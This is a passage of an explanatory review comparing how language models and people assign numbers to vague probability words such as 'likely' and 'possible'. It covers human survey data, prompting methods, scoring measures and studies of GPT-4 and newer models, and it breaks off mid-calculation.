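# How Language Models Turn Vague Words for Probability, Frequency, Quantity and Time into Numbers, Compared with People

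## How do people and language models turn a vague word into a number?

Words such as "likely", "often", "a few" and "soon" give a rough idea of a probability, frequency, quantity or time without stating a number. People can put a number on such a word when asked, and psychologists, statisticians and intelligence analysts have collected these numbers for more than half a century. In the last few years, researchers have asked language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to put numbers on the same words, and have compared the answers with people's.

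Most of that work concerns probability words, words or phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain" that express how probable something is without giving a number. Papers also call them "verbal probability expressions" or "words of estimative probability". Far fewer experiments cover words for frequency, quantity and time. A "reading" of a word is the number a person or model assigns to it when asked.

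Philosophers call a word like "likely" vague because it has no exact boundary. If rain is likely at a 70% chance, it is surely likely at 69% too, but repeating that step eventually leads to percentages that nobody would call likely. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of several decades of research, reports a consensus that probability words cover a fuzzy range of probabilities rather than a single point. Researchers sometimes draw that range as a membership function, a curve that gives every percentage from 0 to 100 a value between 0 (the word does not fit at all) and 1 (it fits completely). One person's curve for "likely" might peak at 75%, fall to 0.5 at 60% and reach 0 at 40%. A survey that asks for a single number can at best find the peak of the curve and does not measure its width.

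Vague words still carry information because people largely agree on their order, though they agree less on which numbers the words stand for. Hardly anyone would put "likely" below "unlikely". Teigen remarks that even a word as elusive as "possible" makes sense when placed between the two.

### The numbers people give

The best-known early account is *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by Sherman Kent of the CIA. It describes an intelligence estimate of March 1951 which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they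 had had in mind. One had been thinking of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest of figures in between. This misunderstanding among the drafters disturbed him more than the one with their readers.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. Their first chart attached odds to eleven phrases, but they dropped it because intelligence evidence never supported such fine distinctions and no reader would have inferred them from the words. The second chart started from the odds and had five bands between impossibility and certainty. "Probable", for example, was to mean 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that attaching odds to words gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. His own usage was not perfectly consistent. The chart puts "probably not" at 30%, and he accepted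 "unlikely" as a synonym for it, but the note below the chart explains "unlikely" as a chance of about one in four.

Kent's chart sets out what the words should mean, but finding out what readers understand by them takes a survey. Kent says that a CIA colleague, David Wark, prompted his own article by taking an interest in this question. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

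In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) tabulated average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Although the studies differed in their instructions, question formats and contexts, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between them. "Certain" averaged 95% rather than 100%, and "impossible" averaged 1% rather than 0%. Mosteller and Youtz also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that adding "very" or a negation such as "un-" halves the distance to the end of the scale that the change moves toward. For example, if "likely" is 70%, "very likely" should be 85%.

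Researchers now often use these averages as a human benchmark for language models' readings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), for instance, scores 19 models against them. The other common benchmark is much smaller. Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider asked his social-media contacts, mostly undergraduates, what percentage they attached to each of 17 phrases. He published the answers of 123 people as the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, which dates the survey to 2019, though later papers often cite it as 2015. The table gives, in percentages, some of his medians, the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and the band in which Kent wanted analysts to use the same word.

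| Word | Median | Middle half of answers | Kent's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95 | 90–98 | 87–99 |
| highly likely | 90 | 80–95 | 87–99 |
| likely | 70 | 65–75 | 63–87 |
| probable | 70 | 60–75 | 63–87 |
| about even | 50 | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| probably not | 25 | 15–30 | 20–40 |
| unlikely | 20 | 10–30 | 20–40 |
| improbable | 10 | 5–22.5 | 20–40 |

The respondents' medians match Kent's figures well for high probabilities and less well for low ones. Kent treated "improbable" as a synonym for "unlikely", but the respondents' median for "improbable" was half their median for "unlikely". "Likely" and "probable" share the same median, which fits an earlier finding by Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, they asked about the words in three ways and found the two stems numerically synonymous. The halving rule gives 85 for "highly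 likely" if "highly" works like "very", which is close to the respondents' median of 90. For "unlikely" it gives 35, half of 70, which is well above their median of 20.

Two features of the University of Illinois data matter when comparing a model with people. First, people usually round. Of the 2,091 answers, 1,795 (85.8%) end in 0 or 5, so a model that answers 72 for "likely" does not differ meaningfully from the human median. Second, a few answers are very far from the rest. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) lists each median from this survey with a measure of how much readings of the word vary, apparently a standard deviation. It is 11.3 points for "likely", 15.0 for "unlikely" and 17.3 for "highly unlikely", although half of all respondents put "highly unlikely" between 5 and 10. Some of the others may have misread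 it as "highly likely". *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) removes answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean to guard against this misreading.

### Averages agree, individuals do not

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a larger and more careful experiment with 924 members of the public, a little over half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For every sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the report's writers had meant to convey. In a second part, 809 people from the same pool gave figures for phrases shown without a sentence around them.

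The mean best estimate for "likely" was 73 in the sentences and 75 for the bare word. For "unlikely" it was 29 and 22. People agree on what "likely" means in the sense that Kent's 75, the undergraduates' 70 and these two means are within five points of one another, even though they span half a century and come from very different groups of people.

Individual answers varied widely. In the sentences, the standard deviation of best estimates was 13.0 points for "likely" and 20.7 for "unlikely". If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of participants would have put "likely" below 60 or above 86, and about a third would have put "unlikely" below 8 or above 50. The average of a large group can therefore be stable from one study to the next even when two members picked at random are 20 points apart. Teigen adds that these individual differences are larger than most people seem to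 realize, and that they occur for all words except those for the midpoint and the two endpoints of the scale.

The greater spread for "unlikely" fits a pattern related to polarity, which is whether a word points towards an event happening ("likely") or not happening ("unlikely"). Wintle and colleagues found more variation for both of their negative phrases than for the positive ones. They mention two possible reasons, neither of which their experiment tested. The first is that a positive word directs attention to reasons why the event might occur, which may make it easier to settle on a number. The second is that people notice events that happen more than events that don't, so they get less practice at judging unlikely ones.

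Defining the words reduces the disagreement but does not eliminate it. The US intelligence community defines "likely" as 55–80%. In the same experiment, 59% of participants' best estimates fell inside the official ranges when they saw the words alone, and 82% did when the range appeared in brackets beside the word. Official definitions also differ between organisations. In Teigen's comparison, "likely" covers 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO.

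Even experts in the same field can read the same word very differently. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that the average readings of professional forecasters and of the people who use their warnings matched well. But 10 of the 19 forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The subject explains part of this, since even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche may seem high to a forecaster, and people's readings shift with how common or serious an event is. It explains less of the disagreement among the forecasters, who share a profession and were reading the same word about the same kind of event.

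People may disagree because they answer carelessly, giving a different number each time, or because each person has a stable meaning for the word. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, according to several earlier reviews, individuals are fairly consistent: one person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Other studies dispute this, mainly because context changes how people interpret the words. Kucharski's dataset should help test this consistency. More than 5,000 people took his online quiz, first judging which of two phrases conveys the higher probability and then giving percentages for 19 phrases. Everyone saw one pair twice, at the start and end of the comparisons, so anyone can check how often people reverse their choice and how often their percentages contradict their earlier comparisons.

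### The split over "possible"

Mosteller and Youtz found that averages varied modestly except for "possible", which "had distinctly different meanings for different people". Petridis and colleagues describe two groups of answers for the word, one near zero and one near fifty. The mean they take from the benchmark is about 37, which would match few of the answers in either group.

Kent had already noticed that "possible" has two uses. In the strict use, it means only that something is not impossible. His example is a horse race in which it is possible for any of ten horses to win, including one with three legs. In the looser use, common in speech, it means a low probability, "say anywhere below 40 or 30 or 20 percent", and ranks below "certain" and "probable". Kent wanted analysts to keep to the strict use and to stop writing "serious possibility".

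His distinction probably explains some of the split, though it doesn't match the two groups exactly. In its strict use, the word fits every number above zero. A respondent who has that use in mind but must type a single number could reasonably choose one close to 0, because the word commits a speaker to nothing higher, or 50, to show that they don't know either way.

The evidence on "possible" is also narrower than citations suggest. Petridis and colleagues also cite Wintle and colleagues for the split, but "possible" was not among that experiment's seven phrases, and Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey left it out too. A model's answer for "possible" therefore needs more caution than its answer for any other common probability word, because there is hardly a single human figure to compare it with.

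### How a model arrives at a number

A language model turns "likely" into a number by predicting text, not by looking the word up in a table. During training it processes very large amounts of text and learns to predict how a text continues. Sileo and Moens describe GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as "trained to estimate text likelihood". That is still the core of later models, although developers now also train chatbots to give helpful answers. Given a prompt (the user's text), the model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or number) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If a user asks what percentage "likely" expresses, the model has a good chance of answering "70", presumably because people often write about likely things and figures of that size in the same passages.

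A model trained to predict text may not learn what probability words mean, so it may not turn them into human-like numbers. Sileo and Moens gave models a short scene followed by one of two statements that differed only in the probability word, such as "It is certain that a man takes a picture" and "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture", and checked which version the model rated as more probable. Guessing would score 50%. Two human annotators scored about 90%, and GPT-2 scored 46%. GPT-2 was very small by current standards, so its score doesn't show how well current models would do.

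A language model's answer continues the prompt, so it depends on how the prompt is worded. In preliminary tests, Petridis and colleagues saw models reverse the scale and give high numbers to improbable events, so they added to the instructions what 0, 50 and 100 mean and that a higher number always means more likely. When they also asked for a short explanation, the confusion returned in some cases. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then gave answers for "impossible" that ranged from near 0 through 50 to 90. Another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, several times estimated how likely it was that anyone would type the prompt instead of interpreting "almost certain", and answered 1. An odd number may therefore result from the prompt rather than from how the model interprets the word, and the only way to tell is to read the model's written reasoning.

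Finally, the answer can depend on chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. For example, if each number is one token, a model might give "70" a probability of 50%, "75" a probability of 30% and "80" a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from these probabilities unchanged, so asking the question ten times will typically produce a mixture of the three answers. At any other temperature *T* above zero, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This raises the probability of "70" to about 66% at a temperature of 0.5 and lowers it to about 42% at a temperature of 2. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer is 70 every time, although small numerical differences between runs can occasionally change it. Ten identical answers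 at temperature zero can therefore come from a model that gave half of its probability to other numbers.

Petridis and colleagues asked each question ten times and left the temperature at each provider's default, reasoning that most people use chatbots that way. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that defaults differ between providers. When one model's answers for a word vary more than another's, the cause may be the temperature setting rather than anything the models learned about the word.

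### Why the comparison matters

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a new tablet will give her headaches, and it replies that headaches are unlikely. In the University of Illinois survey, a quarter of the respondents put "unlikely" at 10% or lower and another quarter at 30% or higher, so one patient could take the reply to mean a risk of one in ten and another a risk of three in ten. A family doctor's words can be misread in the same way, but a doctor can notice when a patient looks puzzled, and a widely used model's habits with the word affect many more people than one doctor's do.

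Petridis and colleagues point out that this problem is separate from whether the model has its facts right. A model could have the correct risk of headaches and still leave the patient with a wrong figure, if it uses a word for one number and she reads it as another. The same mismatch can occur when the model interprets her words, for example when she types that her doctor called a serious cause "unlikely" and asks what to do next. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) extends the concern to models that exchange text with other models, where a "probably" may pass through several systems before a person sees it.

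## How is a model's reading of a vague word compared with people's?

Researchers comparing a model's reading of a vague word with people's must choose how to ask the question, which human answers to use and how to measure the difference. Published studies differ on all three, and some of their apparent disagreements about how human-like the models are come from these choices rather than from the models.

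### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask about the word by itself. Petridis and colleagues asked each model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that "the event described by the word" will happen, for each of eleven words. This separates the meaning of the word from any opinion about a particular event. It also resembles the University of Illinois survey, in which people gave percentages for phrases without a sentence around them.

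The drawback of presenting a word without context is that readers have to imagine one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of how language models express uncertainty, cites experiments in which people gave the same word a higher number when the event was common or its consequences were severe. If people assume the word describes tomorrow's weather and a model responds as if it describes a drug's side effects, their numbers may differ even if they would match in the same context.

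Explaining the scale can also reveal some of the answers. Petridis and colleagues defined 0, 50 and 100 to stop models from reversing the scale. Given those definitions, a model is very unlikely to misplace "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", so its agreement with people on these three is weak evidence that it understands them.

A second approach puts the word in a sentence. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, wrote 15 short sentences with a blank, such as "They will … launch before us", and filled the blank with each of the 17 phrases from the University of Illinois survey. After a sentence with "probably", for example, they asked "with what probability do you think they will launch before us?" Using 15 sentences keeps one odd sentence from deciding the result. But the question is about how likely the launch is, not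 what the speaker meant, so the answer may mix the meaning of the word with the model's own estimate for the event. A model may well have its own estimate for another of the sentences, which says that a museum gets crowded on weekends. The 123 people in the benchmark hadn't seen any of these sentences, so a difference between their answers and the model's could also come from the added context.

Belem and colleagues had participants read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and give the probability from the speaker's point of view. The main human experiment used 60 statements that an outsider couldn't judge, such as that the speaker's boss has two pets. Each of 94 people answered twice for each of 14 phrases, which gave 188 answers per phrase. The models then received very similar questions about the same statements, so the human and model conditions match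 much better than in the comparison by Tang and colleagues. The task is also close to what a chatbot does when a user repeats a doctor's remark.

The method can fail if the model answers with its own belief instead of Sonia's, which is why the statements had to be uncheckable. Readings from one phrasing also may not carry over to another. Belem and colleagues note that people take "I am almost certain" to express a different kind of uncertainty from "I believe it is almost certain".

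The fourth approach is a coordination game, in which two players do better the more closely their choices match. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024), the first player receives a number, such as 63%, and picks a word to convey it, such as "likely". The second player sees only the word and tries to recover the number. If she guesses 70%, the error is 7 percentage points. The score doesn't depend on how a dictionary or an official scale defines the word.

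The experiment covered only the second half of the game. The experimenters supplied 23 phrases in random order and, because there was no hidden number to recover, scored players by how close their answers were to one another's. In one question, printed in a preprint of the study, *Use of Probabilistic Phrases in a Coordination Game* (2023), players imagine being a doctor who tells a patient how probable a headache is as a side effect, then say what probability the doctor is trying to communicate with "almost certain". Players therefore answer as the speaker, although the game describes a listener. Their answers measure what they would mean by a phrase, which could differ from what they would understand on hearing it.

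Two outlying answers from GPT-4 show how fragile such a test can be. In the investment version, which asked about the probability that a client's investments would increase in value, GPT-4 put "low risk" at 85%. Its explanation described low risk as good for the investor, which is a reasonable use of the phrase but does not express a low probability. In the medical version, it put "not certain" at 95%, after giving the same phrase 50% in the investment version. Maloney and colleagues ran the medical version four more times and did not get 95% again. Because they had decided in advance to report only the first run, the 95% stayed in the main data, but they excluded both outliers from the statistical analyses in the main text.

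Repeating a prompt reveals stray answers, but it doesn't show how the prompt's wording affects the answers. When Petridis and colleagues also asked for a short explanation, most models' answers for a given word varied less between repeats, but the models differed more from one another. Testing only one of the two prompts would not have shown that the figures for spread depended on the prompt.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, infer the number instead of asking for it. They had models answer test questions in mathematics, science and medicine and express their confidence in words. They then fitted to each word the number *c* that best predicts whether the answers are right, by minimizing the average of −*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*), where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If each answer contains one such word, *c* is the share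 of answers with that word that are right, so "likely" gets 0.80 if 80 of 100 answers marked "likely" are right. The full method averages the numbers when an answer contains several words, and moves the numbers for phrases with similar meanings closer together because some phrases are rare.

This method measures how often a model is right when it uses "likely", not what probability it takes the word to mean. An overconfident model might read "likely" as 80% but be right only 60% of the time when it uses it, and the method would assign the word 60%. The gap between that figure and the human one therefore combines any difference in meaning with the effect of overconfidence.

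The human data need the same scrutiny. Duan and colleagues built their benchmark of 115 phrases by pooling studies that had collected percentages, ranges and ratings on a scale of fixed steps. The pool covers far more phrases than any one survey, but some of the gap between a model and the pooled figures may come from converting ratings to percentages. Averages such as Mosteller and Youtz's allow a comparison of means, but measuring how often a model matches individual people requires the individual answers.

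### Ways of scoring

This example uses the sample sizes from Tang and colleagues, with invented answers, to show how the main measures work. Suppose 123 people read "likely": 18 say it means 60%, 37 say 70%, 25 say 75%, 25 say 80% and 18 say 90%. A model is given the word in 15 sentences and outputs 70% every time.

The *absolute difference of medians* is the distance between the middle answer of the model and the middle answer of the people:

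|median(model) − median(people)| = |70 − 75| = 5

The difference from the human median doesn't reflect how spread out the answers are, and it changes in jumps because people round their answers. If seven of the people who said 75 had said 70, the human median would be 70 and the difference would be zero.

*Mean absolute error*, as Belem and colleagues define it, is the distance between the two means for each word, averaged over all the words. With only one word, it is

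|mean(model) − mean(people)| = |70 − 74.5| = 4.5

A person picked at random from the 123 would be 7.0 points from the human mean on average. The score's name usually refers to the average size of individual errors, but here errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that answered 50 half the time and 100 the other half would average 75 and score better than one that always answered 70. A model can also do worse than 25, the expected score for random answers, which Belem and colleagues describe as the upper limit. OLMo (7B), a small open model, scored 33.7 in one of their later tests.

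*Proportional agreement* is the share of people who gave the same number as the model. If *P*(*k*|*u*) is the share of people who answered *k* for the word *u*, an answer of *k* scores *P*(*k*|*u*). The model's 70 matches 37 of 123 people:

*P*(70|likely) = 37/123 ≈ 30%

People can be scored in the same way. The 18 who said 60 each get 18/123, the 37 who said 70 each get 37/123, and so on, so the average person scores the sum of the squared shares:

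Σₖ *P*(*k*|*u*)² = (18² + 37² + 25² + 25² + 18²)/123² ≈ 22%

This sum can never exceed the largest single share, so always giving the most common answer scores at least as well as the average person. In the data of Belem and colleagues, this strategy would score 27.6% on average over the 14 phrases, while individual people scored 17.6%. A model can therefore score higher than people on this measure by always giving the most common number.

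Proportional agreement also gives no credit for a close answer. In the example, an answer of 65 scores zero, the same as an answer of 5. Belem and colleagues acknowledge the related drawback that the measure penalises any departure from the most common answer, even where a serious or rare event would justify one.

*Discordance*, from Maloney and colleagues, does reward near misses. It treats a player's answers to all the phrases as one list and measures the distance between every two lists. If *pᵢₖ* is player *i*'s answer to phrase *k*, the discordance of player *i* is

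*Dᵢ* = Σⱼ≠ᵢ √( Σₖ (*pᵢₖ* − *pⱼₖ*)² )

Although their text speaks of summed squared distances, the formula squares only the differences within each distance and then takes the root. One large miss still counts for more than several small ones: being 20 points off on one phrase gives a distance of 20, while being 5 points off on each of four phrases gives 10. The model has one more person to differ from than each person does, so its total has to be scaled down, by 122/123 in the example. (The printed formula uses the same letter for the number of phrases and the number of people, but the correction only makes sense for people.)

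With a single word, each distance is the difference between two answers. The model's discordance is then 908, while the people average 1,198. Only the 25 people who said 75 have a clearly lower discordance than the model, at 850 each.

The *Mann-Whitney test* asks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same pool. Matching each of the model's 15 answers with each of the 123 human answers gives 1,845 pairs. The model's number is higher in 270 of them, lower in 1,020 and equal in 555. The statistic *U* counts one side's wins plus half the ties, and researchers use the smaller of the two values:

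*U* = 270 + 555/2 = 547.5

Tang and colleagues give an equivalent formula based on ranks, *U*₁ = *n*₁*n*₂ + *n*₁(*n*₁ + 1)/2 − *R*₁, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answers in the two groups and *R*₁ is the sum of the first group's ranks when all the answers are ranked together. If both sets came from the same pool, *U* should be close to half the number of pairs, 922.5. A gap at least as large as the one in the example would then arise by chance in about 0.8% of cases (*p* ≈ 0.008, or 0.010 without the usual correction for ties), which is below the conventional 5% threshold for concluding that the model differs from people.

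### Different from people, but closer to them than they are to each other

The model in the example therefore differs significantly from people and also agrees with them better than they agree with one another. About eight of 15 people drawn at random from the 123 would give an answer above 70, and none of the model's answers are above 70, so the rank test detects a difference. But 70 is the best possible answer for matching one randomly chosen person.

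A second invented model, which says 75 every time, gets the opposite verdicts.

| Measure | Model that says 70 | Model that says 75 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the human median | 5 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Difference from the human mean | 4.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Proportional agreement | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| Discordance | 908 | 843 | 1,198 |
| Rank test, *p* | 0.008 | 0.53 | – |

The second model matches the median exactly and passes the rank test, yet it matches fewer people than the average person does. Real studies can differ in this way too. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-4's readings differ from people's for 12 of 17 phrases, while Belem and colleagues report that GPT-4 agrees with people better than individual people do. The two studies also used different questions and human samples, but their conclusions could both be true even if the questions and samples had been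 the same.

The result of a rank test also depends heavily on how many answers the model gives. If the first model had answered 70 only five times, *p* would be about 0.11, and its difference from people would not count as significant. Tang and colleagues also report the *rank-biserial correlation*, which here is 0.41 whether the model answers five times or fifteen. It equals 1 − 2*U*/(*n*₁*n*₂), or the share of pairs in which the person's number is higher minus the share in which the model's is higher. Tang and colleagues set the temperature to zero and varied the sentence, so the model's 15 answers reflect differences between sentences and can't be treated as coming from 15 independent readers, as the human answers can.

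## How close are models to people on probability words overall?

Most language models put probability words in the same order as people do, and the better ones give numbers well within the range of human answers. Researchers disagree about how human-like that makes them. Four studies have compared models with people on a whole list of probability words. Three of them, all from 2024, tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In one, GPT-4's answers differed from people's no more than people's answers differed from one another. In another, it agreed with people better than the average person did, and in the third it differed from them on most of the words. The fourth study, from August 2026, found that much newer models matched people closely overall, though most of their numbers were a little higher.

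### Three tests of GPT-4

*A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 phrases, from "never" to "certain", on GPT-4 and 50 people from New York University's participant pool. Half the people answered as a doctor describing the risk of a headache, and the other half as a financial consultant describing the chance that a client's investments would grow. GPT-4 played both roles, with a restart in between so that its first set of answers couldn't influence the second. Both the people and GPT-4 chose from multiples of 5%.

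The main measure was discordance, the total distance between one player's answers and everyone else's. GPT-4's discordance was below the human median in both roles, so at least half of the people disagreed with the other players more than GPT-4 did. This result probably leaves out GPT-4's two outlying answers, for "low risk" and "not certain", which could raise its discordance. If GPT-4 differed from another player by 15 points on each of 22 phrases, the distance between them would be √(22 × 15²) ≈ 70. A 65-point difference on the remaining phrase would raise it to about 96.

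A low total can also hide a consistent pattern. Maloney and colleagues plotted the median human answer for each phrase against GPT-4's answer and fitted a straight line for each role:

investment: human median ≈ 1.59 + 0.833 × GPT-4's answer

medical: human median ≈ 11.35 + 0.825 × GPT-4's answer

Perfect agreement would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The median person's answers covered a narrower range than GPT-4's. Where GPT-4 answered 90%, these lines put the median person at about 77% in the investment role and 86% in the medical role. Where it answered 10%, they put the median person at about 10% and 20%.

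The method may explain some of this, because random error in the values on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, and GPT-4's values came from a single run. When Maloney and colleagues compared the two groups of people, the slope was also below 1, at 0.907, though not significantly.

The players also rated how ambiguous each phrase was, from 0 to 100, and GPT-4 did worse on this task. The slopes were 0.53 and 0.71, which suggests that its ratings varied much more from phrase to phrase than people's. But ambiguity has no standard scale, and Maloney and colleagues conclude only that GPT-4 failed to anticipate how people would use the 0 to 100 scale.

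Tang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in their preprint of May 2024. They compared the University of Illinois survey with answers from GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and two small Llama 2 models from Meta. They also tested ERNIE-4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, with Chinese prompts. In the short English sentences, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. Chance can't explain these counts, because 17 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce only about one false alarm for each model if it matched people perfectly. The Llama 2 models' answers were broadly similar to those of the two GPT models but often further from people's.

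GPT-4's median equalled the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but was 10 points away for "unlikely" and 15 points away for "likely". For "unlikely", about half of the people surveyed were at least as far from the human median as GPT-4 was. The mismatch is clearer for "likely", because at least half of the people were within 5 points of the median.

The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*. Ballon reports 13 significant differences out of 17 in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, a news article that the researchers' institute published in April 2026. He doesn't say which model the figure refers to, so it is unclear how it relates to the 11 and 12 in the preprint.

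In the third study, Belem and colleagues tested ten models at temperature zero on 14 phrases, using the same 60 uncheckable statements they had shown to 94 people in the United States. In the table, higher proportional agreement and lower mean absolute error indicate a closer match with people.

| Who answered | Proportional agreement (%) | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common human answer | 27.6 | – |
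| Gemini | 25.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 23.6 | 5.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 5.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 7.2 |
| ChatGPT | 19.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Average individual | 17.6 | 8.9 |
| OLMo (7B) | 11.1 | 21.4 |
| Gemma (2B) | 8.1 | 20.2 |

The first seven models in the table agreed with people significantly better than the average individual did, and had smaller errors. GPT-4 matched a randomly chosen person about one time in four, compared with about one time in six for the average individual. Llama 3 (8B) agreed with people about as well as the average individual did, but its mean readings were further off. Two small models, OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B), were the only ones that did not give higher numbers for phrases that people consider more certain.

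Belem and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to models giving typical answers more consistently than individual people do. The comparison of errors also favours the models because a model's mean covers many more statements than a person's. Each person judged a phrase only twice, so one unusual answer could move that person's mean a long way.

The results also depend on temperature. On a second set of statements, which readers could check against general knowledge, GPT-4o's mean answers were about 20 points lower at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. This difference is larger than most of the gaps between models and people in the table, so results at temperature 0 may not match the answers users get from a chatbot with other settings.

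### Newer models

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, from small ones that anyone can download, such as Mistral-7B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eleven of the 19 come from OpenAI, so averages over all the models reflect that company's models more than any other's. The researchers compared the models' readings of 11 bare words with Mosteller and Youtz's averages.

Petridis and colleagues report that the models' averages followed the human order from "impossible" to "certain", although they say in one place that this held for all the models and in another that it held for nearly all. The models matched the human benchmark almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but the prompt had given them those three numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also rated most of the other words somewhat higher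 than people did.

The results for pairs of opposites show roughly how much higher the models' readings were than people's. For each pair, Petridis and colleagues added the two average readings and subtracted 100. For "likely" and "unlikely", this gives −4.3 for the models and −15 for people, so the models' readings were (15 − 4.3)/2 ≈ 5.4 points higher per word on average. The same calculation gives 3.6 points for "probable" and "improbable", 1.4 for "very likely" and "very unlikely", and 1.0 for "certain" and "impossible". Over all eight words, the models' readings were less than 3 points higher on average.

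That is small compared with the differences between people, but it understates how far some models are from the benchmark. The sum for "probable" and "improbable", for example, had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across the models. A model that gave one word of a pair too high a number and the other too low a number could also have a perfect sum. Because the benchmark consists of averages, Petridis and colleagues couldn't check whether the models were closer to it than individual people are. Belem and colleagues did check this with their own data.

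Asking for an explanation didn't bring the models closer to people. Most models' answers stayed higher than people's, and for some smaller models, including Llama 3 (8B) and Alibaba's Qwen-14B, the gap for "possible" and "probable" seemed to grow.

Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-4o are the only models that both Belem and colleagues and Petridis and colleagues tested. Llama 3 (8B) did poorly in both studies. Its mean error was larger than the average individual's in Belem and colleagues' study, and it was one of the two models with the largest deviations on "unlikely" and "improbable" in Petridis and colleagues' study. The two teams used different questions and human data, so this weakness probably comes from the model rather than from one particular prompt.

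A larger or more recent model isn't always closer to people. Llama 3 (70B) did much better than Llama 3 (8B), but GPT-4o scored lower than the older GPT-4. Tang and colleagues found GPT-3.5 generally closer to people than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 is better at most other language tasks. Belem and colleagues found GPT-4 closer to people than the model they call ChatGPT, which is probably GPT-3.5. Petridis and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't reliably remove the upward shift.

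Nobody has shown why models give such human-like numbers. Belem and colleagues found no similar tasks in the publicly available data that developers use to train models to follow instructions. Petridis and colleagues suggest that models learn how probability words rank from the large body of text they first train on, and that they don't need to be large or specially trained to do so, since even their small models kept the ranking. The failures of OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B) count somewhat against this, although those two models had the harder task of working out what a named speaker believed.

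### Why the verdicts differ

The three studies from 2024 may not have tested exactly the same version of GPT-4. Tang and colleagues used a June 2023 version through OpenAI's API, with the temperature set to zero, while Maloney and colleagues used an interface that limited how many runs they could make. But the studies' methods differ enough to produce different conclusions even with identical models.

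The choice of measure can reverse a verdict by itself, as the results for ERNIE-4.0 show. Tang and colleagues applied two measures to the same answers. The rank test found significant differences from people for 12 of the 17 phrases, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence was low for 16 of them. To calculate this divergence, they sorted the answers into 20 bins, each five percentage points wide, and compared how the two groups filled them:

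*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σᵢ *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*))

*P*(*i*) and *Q*(*i*) are the shares of each group's answers in bin *i*, and the result is zero if the two shares are equal in every bin. The result doesn't depend on the distance between bins, so a model that answers 75 instead of 70 can score as badly as one that answers 10. The result is also infinite if *Q* is zero in a bin where *P* isn't. With 15 model answers, at least five of the 20 bins are empty, so the result can depend heavily on how the researchers handle empty bins.

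A small but consistent shift can be significant on the rank test even when a model does well on discordance and proportional agreement. For example, GPT-3.5's median for "probable" was only 5 points from the human median, but the difference was significant at the 1% level.

The rank test's dependence on the number of answers also affects the count of significant differences. If 15 model answers and 123 human answers come from the same pool, and ties are rare, the statistic *U* has a standard deviation of

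√(15 × 123 × (15 + 123 + 1)/12) ≈ 146

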